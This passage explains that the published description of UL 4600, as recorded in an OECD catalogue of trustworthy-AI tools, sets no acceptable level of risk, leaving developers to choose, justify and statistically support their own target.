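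Neither standard's published description specifies how many failure-free decisions are enough. According to the UL 4600 entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which predates the standard's third edition, UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk. The developer has to choose a target such as one in a million, justify it, and show that the tests were large enough to support it.
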